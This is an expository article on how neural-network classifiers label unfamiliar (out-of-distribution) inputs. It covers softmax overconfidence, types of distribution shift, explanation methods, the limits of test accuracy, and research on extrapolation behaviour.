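# Explaining classifier decisions on unfamiliar inputs

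## Classifiers, training data and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. A spam filter is a classifier with two labels. Image classifiers built on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, usually have 1,000. Engineers train a classifier on examples that people have labelled, adjusting the numbers inside it until its outputs mostly match those labels. They then use it on new inputs, and it assigns a label to every one, including some that look nothing like the training examples.

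*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), describes a food classifier whose users upload selfies. An ordinary classifier labels each selfie as some dish instead of rejecting it, as a good system would. The survey dates the term "out-of-distribution detection" to 2017, and research under that name mostly concerns detecting such inputs. A wider question is how people should interpret the label and any explanation of it when the input may be out-of-distribution.

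A classifier trained on ordinary photographs of pets to assign the labels cat and dog illustrates most of the difficulties. It might be given a drawing of a cat, a photograph of a dog of an unusual breed, or a photograph of an airplane. The first two have correct labels, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the airplane as an example of an input that the model cannot label correctly.

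### From input to label

Most current image classifiers are neural networks, which are stacks of layers that each compute new numbers from the output of the layer before. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) explains that early layers usually respond to simple shapes and colours, and later layers combine these into parts of objects. The layer just before the output holds a vector called the features of the input, and the space of all such vectors is the feature space. Two photographs that the network processes in much the same way lie close together in this space, even if their pixels are very different.

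A final layer turns the features into one score per label. These scores are the logits. A logit can be any real number, positive or negative, so the cat-dog classifier might produce 2 for cat and 0 for dog. To get probabilities out of them, the network applies the softmax function. With $K$ labels and logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of label $j$ for input $x$ is

$$p(y=j \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(z_k)}.$$

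The exponential makes every term positive, and the denominator is the sum of all the numerators, so the probabilities of all $K$ labels add up to exactly 1, whatever the input. For logits of 2 for cat and 0 for dog, the probability of cat is $7.39/(7.39+1)$, or about 0.88, and the probability of dog is about 0.12. The classifier outputs the label with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

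So the known labels share all of the probability, leaving nothing for "none of these". *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) traces this to softmax's closed-world assumption that every input belongs to one of the predefined classes. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) points out that a cat-dog classifier has to call a cactus a cat or a dog. The same applies to the airplane.

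The network may give the airplane low scores for both labels, but softmax would hide this. Logits of −8 and −10 give the same 0.88 as logits of 2 and 0, because adding the same number to every logit multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits. Since ordinary training corrects the network through these probabilities, it gives the overall level of the logits no definite meaning. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), an early and influential study of the problem, warned against taking a softmax probability at face value as a measure of confidence.

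An obvious solution is to add a third label, "anything else", but someone must then choose training examples to represent everything else. Li and colleagues tried this on a small scale by training a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" examples. They then tested it on the remaining classes in the same image collection. The extra label worked for bottles and cans, which resemble the "other" examples, but not reliably for hamsters and mice, which are closer to the classes the network was meant to recognise. An extra label may be a good solution if the designers can predict what kinds of unfamiliar inputs will appear, but a self-driving car encounters different kinds each time.

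### The training distribution, and ways to fall outside it

The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training examples are assumed to come. Nobody writes it down. For the cat-dog classifier, it would be something like "photographs of pets, in the proportions our sources supply them", and the engineers have only a finite sample from it. Standard theory assumes that later inputs are independent draws from the same distribution.

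An unfamiliar input is one unlike the training data. Researchers also call such inputs novel, or out-of-distribution (OOD). *Radial Prediction Layer* calls an input novel when the probability of drawing it as a training example is close to zero. This definition doesn't specify how the input differs from the training data, which matters a lot for what the classifier should do.

The drawing of a cat is a case of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the old labels still apply. In the notation of *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ differs between training and use, while $P(y \mid x)$, the distribution of labels given an input, stays fixed. Researchers have large image collections for testing classifiers under this shift. Those described in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) include ImageNet-Sketch, which has roughly 50 sketches for each of the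 1,000 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 renditions of 200 classes as cartoons, embroidery, origami, toys and other forms. An origami swan still counts as a swan, and the tests measure whether the classifier labels it as one.

The airplane is an example of semantic shift because it belongs to a class that the classifier has no label for. The true labels and the training labels do not overlap, so the classifier cannot give a right answer, however well it distinguishes cats from dogs.

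Covariate and semantic shift can vary independently. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as separate axes and uses driving as an example. A bicycle is a semantic shift for a system with no bicycle label, whereas nightfall leaves the categories unchanged but may still degrade performance. A drawing of an airplane would involve both shifts.

Yang and colleagues say it is controversial whether a detector should flag the drawing of the cat at all. In most applications people want the classifier to handle drawings rather than flag them, so mainstream research on detection has concentrated on semantic shift. The survey makes an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where it may be right to refuse any input that departs from the training data, even if it belongs to a known class.

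It is harder to say whether the unusual dog falls outside the training distribution. Photographs of such dogs may well belong to it, with very low probability. Li and colleagues point out that an input from a thinly populated region of the training distribution does not show that the distribution has shifted. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) models each class as a mixture of subpopulations (birds of many species, in close-up, in foliage, against the sky), with a few common ones and a long tail of rare ones. Suppose that one pet photograph in 10,000 shows the unusual breed and that the engineers collect 10,000 photographs. The chance that none of them shows the breed is $(1 - 1/10{,}000)^{10{,}000}$, about 37%. If none does, the dog is unlike anything in the training data but is still a legitimate draw from the training distribution.

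Feldman also shows how common near-misses of this kind are. In his numerical example, there are 50,000 kinds of item, each with a frequency proportional to one over its rank, and a sample of 50,000 items. About 17% of the sampled items are the only one of their kind in the sample. He argues that a single item is not enough to tell whether its kind is atypical but likely to appear again, or so rare that it will almost never recur. This is a problem for anyone who removes "outliers" from a dataset, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) lists deleting rare but valid examples among the common mistakes.

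Whether the photograph counts as a real shift also depends on how the engineers collected their training pictures. If they had taken them all from a source that excludes the breed, the photograph would reflect a shift in the mix of subpopulations. *BREEDS* (2020) builds tests of this sort from ImageNet, using subpopulations of a known class that were absent from training. The models of the time did badly on these tests, but the change made little difference to human volunteers.

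### Three kinds of explanation

There are several families of methods for explaining why the classifier answered "cat", and three matter most for unfamiliar inputs.

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a share of the responsibility for the output. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines it as a vector $[e_1, \dots, e_D]$ with one importance score for each of the $D$ input features. (The word "feature" here means a piece of the input, such as a pixel or an image region. It has nothing to do with the internal features above, and the literature uses the same word for both.) For images the scores usually become a heat map. In *Grad-CAM* (2016), by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, the method starts from the grids of numbers, $A^k$, that a late layer computes across the image. It measures how strongly the logit for a class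 $c$ would respond to small changes in each grid, averages that response over the grid to get a weight $\alpha_k^c$, and computes

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values by zero, so that only regions that speak for the class remain. On a photograph of a cat and a dog together, the map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog.

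A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the label. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) uses a cat-dog classifier trained on images of 64 by 64 pixels. For a picture of a dog, the method produces a map of the pixels to brighten or darken until the output flips to "cat". Pixel maps can be hard to read. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) instead look for a patch in a picture from the other class that pushes the classifier towards that class when pasted into the original.

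Similar training examples can also help explain a decision. Papernot and McDaniel's method takes the input's representation at each layer of the network and retrieves the training examples with the nearest representations. For a photograph of a tabby, it might return several other tabbies, all labelled "cat". Papernot and McDaniel illustrate the method with a picture of a panda, whose nearest neighbours are pandas at every layer. When an attacker has altered the picture to fool the network, the neighbours' labels no longer agree across layers.

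### Three questions about one decision

A person can ask whether a classifier's label is right, whether the model is uncertain between labels (softmax has spread the probability over several of them), and whether the input is unfamiliar. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The table below shows this with invented but possible outputs from the cat-dog classifier.

| Input | Output and confidence | Is the label right? | Uncertain between labels? | Unfamiliar? |
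|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a dog | cat, 0.90 | No | No | No |
| Ordinary photograph of a cat beside a dog | cat, 0.51 | Only half the story | Yes | No |
| Drawing of a cat | cat, 0.95 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dog of an unusual breed | cat, 0.55 | No | Yes | Yes, though legitimate |
| Airplane | dog, 0.97 | No right label exists | No | Yes |

The top row is ordinary error, which can occur even when the input is familiar. The classifier in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, for example, got 97.8% of its test pictures right and about one in 45 wrong, and those errors can be explained without assuming the pictures were unfamiliar.

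*A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* gives the example of a photograph of both animals. The network may assign them equal probabilities because it detected both clearly, and it might have given each 0.9 if the probabilities didn't have to sum to one. Papernot and McDaniel note that equal probabilities can also arise when the training data included nothing similar and the network is extrapolating. The probabilities alone don't show whether the network detected both animals or was extrapolating.

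Li and colleagues distinguish "label uncertainty", about which known label is correct, from "OOD uncertainty", about whether the input comes from the training distribution at all, and they find that the two can differ in real networks. ImageNet photographs to which several labels apply produced markedly higher label uncertainty than other ImageNet photographs, even though the networks were trained on ImageNet. Pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, produced about as much label uncertainty as ordinary ImageNet pictures. The striped textures are a real example of the case that the airplane in the table illustrates as a thought experiment.

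Many papers draw a similar contrast between two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the data, as with a handwritten 3 that could pass for an 8, the example in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020). Epistemic uncertainty is about which parameter settings are correct, given limited data, and it usually grows with distance from the training examples. *JUCAL* (2026) uses a thought experiment to argue that epistemic uncertainty is still not the same as unfamiliarity. An input can be such an extreme version of its class that it lies far from all the training data but still quite certainly belongs to that class. For example, a dog with every doglike trait exaggerated would be unfamiliar, but there would be little reason to doubt the label.

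The central claim about classifier decisions on unfamiliar inputs is that a person needs to find out whether the input is unfamiliar before judging the label or its explanation. Until they know, they can't trust the label based on the classifier's past record or interpret the explanation in the usual way.

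## Why test accuracy does not vouch for an unfamiliar input

Engineers usually judge a classifier by its test accuracy, which is the share of correct labels on examples that they kept out of training. Suppose that the cat-dog classifier gets 98% of its test photographs right. Someone then gives it a drawing, and it outputs "cat". It is tempting to conclude that this label has a 98% chance of being right. The argument against doing so is short:

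1. Test accuracy is an estimate of how often the classifier is right on average over the training distribution.
2. An unfamiliar input has little or no weight in that average.
3. Therefore test accuracy puts no useful limit on how often the classifier is wrong about inputs of that kind.

Step 1 holds because engineers normally split one collection of examples into training and test sets. Step 3 does not imply that the label is probably wrong.

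### Early versions of the argument

The worry dates back at least to the early 1990s. Pomerleau (1992), in *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, suggested that an input's novelty could show whether a particular network was suitable for the task. His networks steered a test vehicle using camera images of 30 by 32 pixels. Each learned from several hundred images, collected in about three minutes while a person drove a quarter to half a mile. A network trained on a single-lane path would still output a steering direction on a two-lane street.

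Pomerleau gave the network a second set of outputs and trained it to reproduce the input image from its hidden layer, the layer between input and output. This layer had far fewer units than the image had pixels, so it could encode only the regular features of the training images, such as road edges and lane markers. The network reconstructed images with other features poorly. He defined the reconstruction error as $1 - \rho(I, R)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the pixel values of the input image $I$ and its reconstruction $R$.

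He then compared this number with the steering error (the difference between the network's steering and a person's) on a quarter-mile stretch of road that went from one lane to two. The two errors had a correlation of 0.92. The driving system slowed down when the reconstruction was poor. It could also run several networks at once and follow whichever reconstructed the current image best, and it drove this way on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour.

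A correlation of 0.92 is very high, but it comes from one stretch of road, and the network happened to steer badly on the unfamiliar part. An unfamiliar road on which the network steered well would have lowered the correlation, and a quarter of a mile is too short to tell how common such roads are. Pomerleau attributed the method's success to the small hidden layer and the narrow range of training situations, and he left open how well it would work outside driving.

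*Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* (Smyth, 1993) addresses what people now call semantic shift. A system that monitors machinery for faults may have training data for only some of the possible faults. Smyth proposed modeling the inputs' probability density alongside the classifier, so that the system could allow for classes missing from its training data.

In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) identified novel inputs as an important potential source of errors in neural networks. Industrial users wanted assurance that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, and Bishop studied how the reliability of a network's outputs relates to the novelty of its inputs. He demonstrated a numerical measure of novelty on a system for monitoring oil flow in pipelines that carry a mixture of fluids.

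The reasoning is easiest to follow for a network that outputs a quantity, such as an amount of oil, and that engineers train by minimising squared error. In his textbook, Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks for Pattern Recognition*, splits the joint density of inputs $x$ and correct values $t$ into $p(t \mid x)\,p(x)$. With that split, the average squared error of a network with output $y(x)$ becomes

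$$\int \big(y(x) - \langle t \mid x\rangle\big)^2\, p(x)\, dx \;+\; \int \mathrm{Var}(t \mid x)\, p(x)\, dx,$$

where $\langle t \mid x\rangle$ is the average correct value for input $x$. The right-hand integral is noise in the data, which no network can remove. In the left-hand integral, $p(x)$ multiplies the gap between the network's output and the best possible output. Where $p(x)$ is close to zero, the output can be wildly wrong at almost no cost. Training hardly corrects such a mistake, and a test on data from the same distribution hardly registers it.

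Bishop's remedy was to estimate $p(x)$. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) describes his rule as a one-sided threshold on the log-likelihood that rejects any input whose estimated density is too low. The same paper suggests that the rule's early success may have been a coincidence or may have depended on the inputs having few dimensions. The point about the weighted average does not depend on how well this detector works.

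### How much an average can hide

For a classifier, let $e(x)$ be the probability that its label for input $x$ is wrong. Its error rate over the training distribution is $R = \int e(x)\,p(x)\,dx$. Now take a group of inputs that makes up a share $s$ of that distribution. Even if every one of the classifier's errors fell inside the group, the error rate there could be at most

$$\frac{R}{s}.$$

If the overall error rate $R$ is 2%, a group that makes up a tenth of the distribution can have an error rate of at most 20%. For a group that makes up a fiftieth, the limit is 100%, so the calculation gives no information. Test accuracy therefore limits the error rate only for groups whose share of the distribution is larger than the overall error rate.

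The unusual dog breed appears in one photograph in 10,000, which is far below that. The classifier could mislabel every dog of this breed and lose only a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy. This can happen without any change in the distribution, so the argument covers rare but legitimate inputs as well as shifted ones. If the training distribution contains no drawings, $s$ is zero for them and no limit can be computed.

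In commercial products, average accuracy has hidden large differences in error rates between groups of people. *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* (Groh, 2022) describes an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of systems that classify the gender of a face. The highest error rate was under 1% for men with light skin and 35% for women with dark skin. The most widely used benchmarks (standard test collections) consisted mostly of light-skinned faces, so a system could do well on them despite making many errors on women with dark skin.

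A classifier's accuracy can change even on a new test set built much like the original. Groh also describes an experiment in which researchers closely followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of labelled pictures. They tested 67 models on the new ImageNet pictures and 34 on the new CIFAR-10 pictures, and accuracy dropped by between 3% and 15%. Neither random sampling error nor any obvious change in the pictures' content seemed to explain the drops. Most people would not call these new pictures unfamiliar, which makes it harder to assume that 98% carries over to drawings.

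### What theory can guarantee about a new distribution

Engineers can adjust a classifier for one common kind of change, a shift in how often each class occurs, without collecting new labelled inputs. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, considers a network trained to separate medical images into "normal" and "tumour". Tumours are rare in screening, so the engineers may include a much larger share of them in the training set. They can then divide each output probability by that class's share of the training set, multiply it by the class's share among the people screened, and rescale the results to sum to one. If half of the training images showed tumours and 1% of the screened patients have one, an output of 0.90 for "tumour" becomes about 0.08.

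This correction works because only the proportions have changed. A tumour looks the same as it did in training, so each image is still familiar. The correction does not help with drawings, because the images themselves are unfamiliar.

For changes in the inputs themselves, the best-known result is a bound by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. Let $h$ be a classifier from some class $H$, such as all the classifiers that one network design can represent. Let $S$ be the distribution that supplied the training examples and $T$ the new distribution, and write $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ for the error rates of $h$ on each. Then

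$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda.$$

In words, the error on the new distribution is at most the error on the old one, plus a measure of how different the inputs are, plus the error that remains for the best single classifier on both. The difference between the inputs depends on what the classifiers in $H$ can distinguish:

$$d(S,T) = 2 \sup_{h,h' \in H} \Big| \Pr_{x \sim S}[h(x) \ne h'(x)] - \Pr_{x \sim T}[h(x) \ne h'(x)] \Big|.$$

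It is large if some pair of classifiers in $H$ mostly agree on one distribution and mostly disagree on the other. The last term is $\lambda = \min_{h' \in H}\,[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')]$.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves this minimum. Whenever $h$ is wrong about an input from $T$, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is at most $\varepsilon_T(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement on $T$. That rate is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T)$ higher than their rate of disagreement on $S$, by the definition of $d$. They can disagree on $S$ only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

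Engineers can estimate $\varepsilon_S(h)$ from the test set. They can estimate $d(S,T)$ from unlabelled photographs and drawings, at least for simple classes $H$. They cannot measure $\lambda$ without labels for the drawings, because it includes an error rate on $T$. They usually have to assume that it is small, meaning that a single classifier could do well on both photographs and drawings. This seems reasonable for cats and dogs, since people can recognize them in both.

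The assumption doesn't make the guarantee useful for a large modern network, however. Such a network is flexible enough that $H$ probably contains two classifiers that agree on nearly every photograph and disagree on nearly every drawing. In that case $\tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T)$ is close to 1, and the bound permits an error rate of about 100%. The bound is also hard to apply to a single strange picture, because it concerns error rates over whole distributions and one picture doesn't reveal which distribution it came from.

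### When unfamiliar inputs turn out fine

An upper limit of 100% on the error rate is compatible with an actual error rate of 3%. How well the classifier does far from its training data depends on whether the pattern it learned continues there. Test accuracy provides little evidence about that, as a one-dimensional example shows.

Suppose the inputs are numbers from two equally common classes, A and B, which are normally distributed with means of −2 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The logarithm of the odds in favour of A is then $-4x$ for an input $x$, so an input of −20 almost certainly belongs to A. A classifier that learned to label every negative number A is almost certainly right about −20, although its training data contained no number near −20.

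If class B instead has a standard deviation of 2, it is more spread out, so inputs below about −6.3 are more likely to come from B, even though they are closer to the centre of A. A classifier that labels every input to the left of the boundary between the two centres "A" is almost certainly wrong about an input of −20. But only about 12 inputs in a million fall below −6.3, so a test set of 10,000 would probably contain none of them, and the engineers would see no sign of the problem.

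*Assessing Deep Neural Networks as Probability Estimators* (2021) reports experiments with real networks on similar artificial data. Most of the large prediction errors occurred where the density was low and training examples were sparse. In one configuration, with a narrow cluster centred on −7, large errors appeared below −10. In another, with clusters centred on −2 and 2, the error stayed low even below −20 and above 20, where the network had seen almost no training examples. The paper concludes that low density and sparse data were necessary for large errors but not sufficient.

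There is still some theoretical support for treating low density as a warning sign. Many networks divide the input space into small regions and apply a different linear function in each. *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks* (2021) derives an error bound for these functions, smoothed across neighbouring regions, and finds that the bound grows as the density of training examples falls. However, a higher bound allows more errors without showing that they occur.

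The largest body of evidence that test accuracy does carry over, in a way, to changed data comes from image classifiers of several years ago. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models' accuracy on familiar test data with their accuracy on data from a changed distribution. The models differed in design, amount of training data and length of training. On variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on satellite and wildlife-camera images, models that did better on the familiar data usually did better on the changed data too. The results fell close to a straight line once both accuracies were rescaled with the probit function (the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution). The relationship was weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for a collection of tissue images.

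Test accuracy is relevant outside the training distribution. When the inputs were going to change, the classifier with the higher test accuracy was generally a good bet. But the line relating test accuracy to accuracy on the new data can't be used to predict the new accuracy unless one knows where it runs. Suppose the line has a slope of 1 on the probit scale. A classifier with 98% test accuracy would get about 85% of the new inputs right if the line were 1 unit below the diagonal, but about 52%, hardly better than guessing between two labels, if it were 2 units below.

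The straightforward way to locate the line is to label some of the new data. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that when accuracy followed a line, the rate at which pairs of networks agreed with each other tended to follow nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so it can partly replace labeling the new data. The method still relies on an observed regularity, and it needs a batch of new inputs, so it helps little with a single drawing.

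Work from 2025 suggests that the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on changed data is also less reassuring than it looked. Groh mentions the standard example of a classifier that learns a shortcut, associating cows with grass and camels with sand. This raises its accuracy on ordinary photographs and lowers it on photographs of cows at the beach. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a test designed to catch harmful shortcuts should not produce a strong positive correlation, because the models that exploit the shortcut most would gain on familiar data and lose on the changed data. Most popular benchmarks do produce one, which on this view may mean that they leave out the most damaging shifts.

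In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for subsets of the changed data in which the relationship reverses, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse. They found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the standard test examples. Because they were looking for reversals, the result doesn't establish how often a user would encounter one. But it does show that accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pictures can rise together closely across a whole collection while the opposite pattern holds in a large part of it. This is the same problem as in step 2, now within the new distribution.

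### What "cannot be trusted" can mean

People who say that a classifier cannot be trusted on unfamiliar inputs may be making either of two claims. The strong claim is that the label is probably wrong. The weak claim is that the classifier's test accuracy can't be used to estimate how likely the label is to be right, so confidence in the label needs other evidence.

The strong claim is true for the airplane without any argument about averages or densities, because the classifier's list has no correct label for it. Every classifier in $H$ has an error rate of 1 on airplanes, so $\lambda$ in the bound is at least 1 however similar the inputs are.

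A drawing of a cat has a correct label, and the classifier may well give it. The strong claim is empirical here, and it is false for some classifiers and some kinds of change. The weak claim still holds, though the evidence about lines qualifies it slightly. Test accuracy can help to choose between classifiers, but 98% accuracy on photographs is not an estimate of accuracy on drawings.

The weak claim also allows a remedy. If the engineers expect drawings, they can collect 100 of them, label them and run the classifier. If it gets 90 right, they can say with 95% confidence that its accuracy on drawings from that source is between about 83% and 95%. This in effect makes drawings familiar for testing, even though the classifier never trained on any.

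Someone who knows only that a picture is unfamiliar has less to go on, because it could be a drawing of a pet, or it could be an airplane, which has no correct label. If a share $a$ of the unfamiliar inputs have no correct label, and the classifier gets a share $r$ of the others right, its accuracy on unfamiliar inputs is $(1-a)\,r$. If half of them are airplanes and the classifier gets 90% of the rest right, its accuracy is 45%. If one in twenty is an airplane, it is about 86%. The test set of pet photographs can't be used to estimate $a$, because $a$ depends on what people will later show the classifier.

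## How a network reaches a label for an unfamiliar input

Test accuracy is a poor guide to how the cat-dog classifier will label a drawing or an airplane. But the network runs the same computation on every input, and researchers have traced that computation on unfamiliar ones. They found that the network labels some of these inputs with near-certainty and gives something close to a default answer for others.

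### Near-certainty far from the training data

In many image classifiers, each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and applies ReLU. If the total is positive, the unit is on and outputs that total. Otherwise, the unit is off and outputs zero. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network only multiplies by and adds fixed numbers, so each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Each possible pattern of on and off units has its own region of the input space and its own set of these functions. Because the network has finitely many units, it has finitely many regions, and the outermost ones extend to infinity.

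Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such networks become almost certain of some label very far out. Take almost any input $x$ and multiply it by a factor $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ grows, the network's confidence approaches 1. The proof is short:

1. The points $\alpha x$ lie on a straight ray. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one cannot come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there.
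2. In that last region, the logit for label $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where the vector $v_k$ and the constant $a_k$ no longer change with $\alpha$.
3. Let $k^*$ be the label with the largest $v_k \cdot x$. Its softmax probability is

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{k \neq k^*} \exp\big(-\alpha\,(v_{k^*}-v_k)\cdot x + a_k - a_{k^*}\big)}.$$

As $\alpha$ grows, every exponent falls towards minus infinity, so the sum vanishes and the probability approaches 1.

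The theorem requires each label to have a different vector $v_k$ within any given region, because the logits of two labels with the same vector would stay a fixed distance apart. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. The word "almost" is needed because the theorem doesn't cover inputs for which two labels tie for the largest $v_k \cdot x$.

Suppose the airplane picture already lies in an outermost region, the two constants are equal, and the logit for "cat" is higher than the logit for "dog" by 1. The confidence in "cat" is then $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. Multiplying every pixel value by 5 raises the difference to 5 and the confidence to 99.3%, and a factor of 10 raises the confidence to 99.995%, although the picture is no more catlike than before. Scaling can also reverse the label. If the constant for "dog" were 3 higher than the constant for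 "cat", the network would label the original picture "dog" with 88% confidence and the picture scaled by 10 "cat" with 99.9% confidence.

Dividing all the logits by a fixed number, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only means that the input has to be larger before the confidence reaches a given level. A rule that rejects low-confidence outputs also fails to catch these inputs. Some other classifiers avoid the problem. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples, so all the logits approach zero far from those examples and the labels get nearly equal probabilities.

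Pixel values have a maximum, so nobody can scale a real image without limit, and Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply directly to images. They started from random noise and increased the scaling factor $\alpha$ until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then cut the scaled values back to the permitted range. For each of the four networks they tested, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still produced confidence above 95%. However, these images are odd, because at a factor of 8.1, about 88% of uniformly random pixel values end up at the maximum, which leaves a nearly white picture.

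Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give low confidence on noise. This raised the median factor for the digit network to about $3 \times 10^{15}$, but the factor for a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, stayed at 9.9.

The theorem matters more directly when an input has no natural maximum, such as time. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, predict the stage of a patient's disease from a brain scan, the patient's history and a point in time, which can be far beyond the training data. They trained on data from 2005 to 2008 and tested partly on scans from 2016 to 2025. They prove that ReLU classifiers, including those that adapt to each patient's history, become overconfident about long-term disease scores. Using a probability distribution over the last layer's weights, instead of one fixed set, reduced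 the overconfidence and improved long-term predictions. The later scans provided only 103 observations, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Many newer networks use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that the theorem does not cover. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compute $x^2$ for inputs between −3 and 3. Given an input of 200, a GELU network returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. Far from the training data, its output followed nearly straight lines on both sides. The outputs of 14 of 15 GELU networks of various sizes grew without limit, while the output of a network with sigmoid units, whose values have an upper limit, levelled off. These networks output a quantity rather than a label, but a classifier's logits are also quantities, so a plain GELU classifier probably has the same tendency towards near-certainty.

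Continuing in a straight line is sometimes correct, as it was for the input of −20 when both classes had the same spread. Rocha and colleagues point out that a ReLU network trained on $|x|$, on an interval that includes the corner, extrapolates with essentially no error because the function is straight on both sides of the corner. But a distant input gets the label "cat" because the logit for "cat" grows fastest in that direction. The high confidence comes from the size of the input and is no extra reason to believe the label.

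### Falling back on a constant answer

A sketch or a rotated digit has ordinary pixel values in an unusual arrangement. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that a network's outputs for inputs like these often drift towards the constant answer that would minimise the average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For an ordinary classifier, this answer gives each label a probability equal to its share of the training data. If 60% of the training photographs showed cats and the rest dogs, the constant answer would be 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog".

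Kang and colleagues tested whether a network's outputs move closer to a constant answer as its inputs become less familiar. They used eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews, and three training objectives. The test collections included sketches and cartoons of ImageNet classes, and skin images from patients in different countries from those in the training data. To measure how unfamiliar a collection was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. A score of 0.5 meant the classifier could not tell them apart, and 1 meant it separated them perfectly. They then measured how far the network's outputs were from the constant answer. This distance tended to be smaller for more unfamiliar collections.

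Kang and colleagues tested networks that predict a number together with its likely error, and found that the predicted error grew as the inputs became less familiar. This fits a move towards the constant answer, which for such a network includes a large likely error because it has to cover the whole range of training examples. Outputs that simply shrank towards zero would not explain the growth, although softmax would turn them into equal probabilities in a classifier.

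One explanation for the drift in a network's outputs on unfamiliar inputs involves its internal features. In a trained network, the weights of each layer respond strongly to only a few directions, and familiar inputs produce vectors that lie mostly along them. Unfamiliar inputs produce vectors that match these directions less well, so the signal from the input weakens from layer to layer. As it weakens, the biases, which are the same for every input, make up more of the output.

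Several measurements support this. In networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the signal in the later layers weakened as the experimenters rotated the digits further or added more noise to the pictures. They also calculated the network's output with the signal in a late layer set to zero, and it was close to the constant answer. A larger ImageNet network showed the same weakening on sketches. The mathematical analysis covers only simplified networks. In these networks, the final bias depends on the labels of the training examples nearest the decision boundary, so it matches the overall mix of labels only if those examples have a similar mix.

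The drift is often partial. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network averaged 95% confidence on its own test images and 80% on photographs of house numbers. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so the constant answer would give each 10%. The network's confidence had moved only a small part of the way there. The Amazon result is weaker evidence than the others because Kang and colleagues kept only reviews the network had classified wrongly, to make the shift larger, and classifiers tend to be less confident about those anyway.

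Kang and colleagues report two cases in which the drift did not occur. When they altered digits to fool the network, the signal became stronger and the outputs moved away from the constant answer. The same happened when they added impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, to photographs of faces. This network predicted age, and the noise raised its predictions. Kang and colleagues suggest that it had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore produce a strong signal if it contains a pattern that the network relies on.

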